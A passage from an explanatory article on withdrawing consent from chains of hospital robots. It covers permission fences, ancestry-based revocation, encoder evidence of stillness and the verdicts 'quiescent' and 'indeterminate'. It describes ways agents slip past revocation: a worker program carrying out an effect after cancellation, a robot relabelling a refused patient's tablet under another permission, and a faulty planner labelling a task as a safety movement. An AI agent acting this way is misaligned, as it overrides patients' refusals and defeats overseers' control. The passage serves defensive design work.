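In the opening example, the server could delete the order once it received notice that version 4 had ended. If the delivery robot picked up the order anyway, its own fence would reject the order. Zhu and Wang prove that the verifier never wrongly reports "quiescent", provided nine assumptions hold. On a ward, the hardest assumption to meet may be that the list is complete. If the hospital has left off a robot that can deliver medicine without passing through a fence, the proof doesn't apply.

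The proof also allows an effect that began after the refusal. If the delivery robot accepts the order after the ledger has retired version 4 but before the robot's own fence is in place, the protocol issues a receipt and lets the delivery finish. The verdict can still be "quiescent" because nothing new can start. A patient who sees the tablet arrive would probably not agree that the chain has stopped, so the robots also need a halt signal that ends work they have already accepted.

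### Tests without a robot

Zhu and Wang tested a version of the protocol in 17 scenarios on one computer. In the central comparison, a separate program scheduled an effect, acknowledged a cancellation and then tried to carry out the effect anyway.

| What the controller did | Scenarios | What happened to the late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | The program carried it out |
| Also ended the permission | 1 | The program carried it out |
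| Also installed a fence | 2 | The fence refused it |

The fence also worked after a restart and when another program was using an outdated copy of the records. All 17 scenarios ended as Zhu and Wang had specified in advance, including two that had to end as "indeterminate" because evidence was missing. They then altered recorded runs in 44 ways and recalculated the checksums so the files looked intact. A separately written checker rejected all 44.

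These results show that the software follows its own rules in the cases its developers thought of, but they can't show how often it would fail on a ward. The "effects" were entries in a local file, and the tests involved no network, outside service or machine. Zhu and Wang state that their certificate doesn't cover whether anything has physically stopped.

### Two patients, one pharmacy robot

Suppose patients A and B use the same pharmacy robot, and A withdraws consent. Switching off the robot would stop B's medicine as well as A's.

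*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor in which every permission an agent passes on has at most one parent, and revoking a permission also revokes everything that descends from it. If B's tasks descend from B's own permission, they are not cancelled.

DelegateGuard was tested on five simulated office workflows, such as sorting email. In each one, a worker program tried to finish its job after the parent task had ended. DelegateGuard blocked all five attempts. An ordinary list of allowed destinations blocked none, because the destinations were still on it. The workers were programs sending data, so the tests don't show what would happen to a robot's movement already under way.

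Ancestry is harder to apply when one job serves both patients. If the pharmacy robot makes a single trip to the ward with both tablets, the trip can have only one parent. If A's permission is the parent, A's refusal also cancels B's delivery. If B's permission is the parent, the trip goes ahead after A refuses, with A's tablet still on board.

Zhu and Wang record every combination of permissions that would be enough for a job, and which combination the job is currently using. The trip might need permission from either A or B, while filming in the room they share might need permission from both.

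| Job | Permission it needs | Cancelling by ancestry after A withdraws | Zhu and Wang's protocol after A withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give A her tablet | A | Ends | Ends |
| Give B his tablet | B | Continues if it descends from B's permission | Continues |
| Drive to the ward | A or B | Depends on which permission is the parent | Continues under B's permission |
| Film in the shared room | A and B | Depends on which permission is the parent | Ends |

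The trip can continue only if it switches from A's permission to B's in a single recorded step while B's permission is still valid. The switch must not change or widen the job. Otherwise, the pharmacy robot could relabel A's tablet as part of B's delivery and give it to A anyway.

Because of this rule, developers should make the drive and the handover of each tablet separate jobs. If they define one job as "take both tablets to the ward and hand them out", B's permission alone isn't enough for it, and the protocol can't remove A's half while keeping the rest. When the drive begins, someone also has to record that either patient's permission is enough for it, because nobody can work that out reliably in the seconds after a refusal.

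For most wards, cancelling by ancestry is probably good enough if each patient's medicine travels separately. It is much simpler, and nobody has to judge which permissions can replace each other. The extra records are worth keeping when a shared trip carries something B can't wait for.

### Putting the fence at the motor controller

The location of the fence determines how far the arm can move after permission ends. Suppose the bedside robot checks permission only when it accepts a new task. If it accepted the tablet delivery two seconds before the fence was in place, the fence would not stop the movement, and the protocol could report "quiescent" while the arm was still approaching the patient's mouth.

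Engineers could instead put the fence in the motor controller, which receives a new command many times a second. At an illustrative 100 commands a second, an arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels only 5 millimetres per accepted command. It would then still need its usual 12.5 centimetres to brake.

Every motor command would have to carry the version number of the permission that authorized it. Comparing that number with the fence should take little time. DelegateGuard's fuller check took 1 to 2 microseconds on an ordinary computer, although a motor controller's chip may be slower.

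The controller also has to brake when it refuses a command, but it must still accept commands for the movements that lead to the safe state. Those commands need a label that only the safety program can issue. If the task planner could issue that label too, a faulty planner could label the tablet delivery as a safety movement.

### Evidence that an arm is still

A "canceled" result may arrive before the arm has stopped. An encoder, a sensor that measures how far a joint has turned, gives more direct evidence.

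The robot should check that every joint stays still for a set time, such as 0.2 seconds, because a single reading of zero speed could come from an arm that is reversing direction. This check can still miss slow movement. If an encoder divides a full turn into 4,096 steps and the hand is 0.8 metres from the joint, one step corresponds to about 1.2 millimetres at the hand (illustrative figures), so an arm creeping at less than about 6 millimetres a second could pass.

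If the brakes hold, the arm can't easily start again or sag under its own weight. But a signal that the brakes have engaged doesn't prove that they grip, because they may be worn. A robot can test them by pushing gently against them with its motors and monitoring the encoders. It should run this test before its shift rather than while its hand is near a patient's face. After a category 2 stop, the motors hold the arm in place and the brakes may never engage, so the robot has to keep monitoring the encoders.

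Before the system tells the patient that everything has stopped, it needs evidence that nothing is moving and that no pending order can start movement again. It has to check both because an arm can be motionless while an order waits in a queue, or still be braking after it has been blocked from accepting further orders.

When a robot is holding someone, the evidence should show that it has reached its safe state rather than that it has stopped moving. For example, it should show that the patient's weight is on the bed and no longer on the robot's arms.

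### A robot that doesn't answer

Suppose the delivery robot doesn't respond to any message after the refusal. It may have stopped with a flat battery, or it may be driving towards the patient with a broken radio. The nurse robot receives nothing in either case.

Zhu and Wang use the same situation to prove a limit on any verifier. They compare two cases that look identical from outside. In the first, the silent program has no work left, and in the second, it still has a task that can take effect. A verifier with the same evidence in both cases must give the same verdict. If it reports "quiescent", it is wrong in the second case, and if it never does, it fails to recognise success in the first. The correct verdict is therefore "indeterminate".

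If a robot can't answer messages, the hospital needs other evidence that it has stopped, such as an expired lease. In the earlier example with a 240-millisecond lease, the bedside arm would be at rest about 0.95 seconds after the system recognised the refusal. That holds only if the arm's timer and brakes work, which the nurse robot can't check without a connection. Zhu and Wang accept expiry as evidence only if the clock is trustworthy and its possible error has a known limit.

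A corridor camera or a nurse can confirm that the robot is standing still, but not whether an old order is waiting in its memory. Staff should therefore switch off the robot's drive or keep it out of service until it reconnects and installs its fence.

### Stop first, prove it later

Proving that the whole chain has stopped requires confirmation from every robot, so one broken radio can delay the proof indefinitely. The bedside arm has 0.45 seconds to start braking and can't wait for that proof. Each robot should therefore stop as soon as it receives the halt signal, and the system should collect the confirmations afterwards.

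The nurse robot shouldn't tell the patient more than the evidence supports at each stage. The times below are illustrative.

| Time after the system recognises the refusal | Evidence so far | What the nurse robot can tell the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | The bedside arm has been still for 0.2 seconds, and its fence is in place | The arm beside her has stopped |
| 5 seconds | The nurse and pharmacy robots have stopped and installed their fences; the delivery robot is silent | The system is still checking one robot |
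| 10 minutes | Staff have found the delivery robot in a lift, and it has reconnected and refused the order | No robot will bring her the medicine under her old permission |

If the robot halts first but waits for the rest of the system before refusing old commands, its arm might stop after half a second and then start again when a delayed command arrives. The bedside robot should therefore install its own fence in the same step as the halt, using the version number of its current task to refuse old commands. If staff ask the patient and the refusal turns out to be a false alarm, they can issue a new version of the task. The delayed command still carries the old number, so it can't restart the arm.
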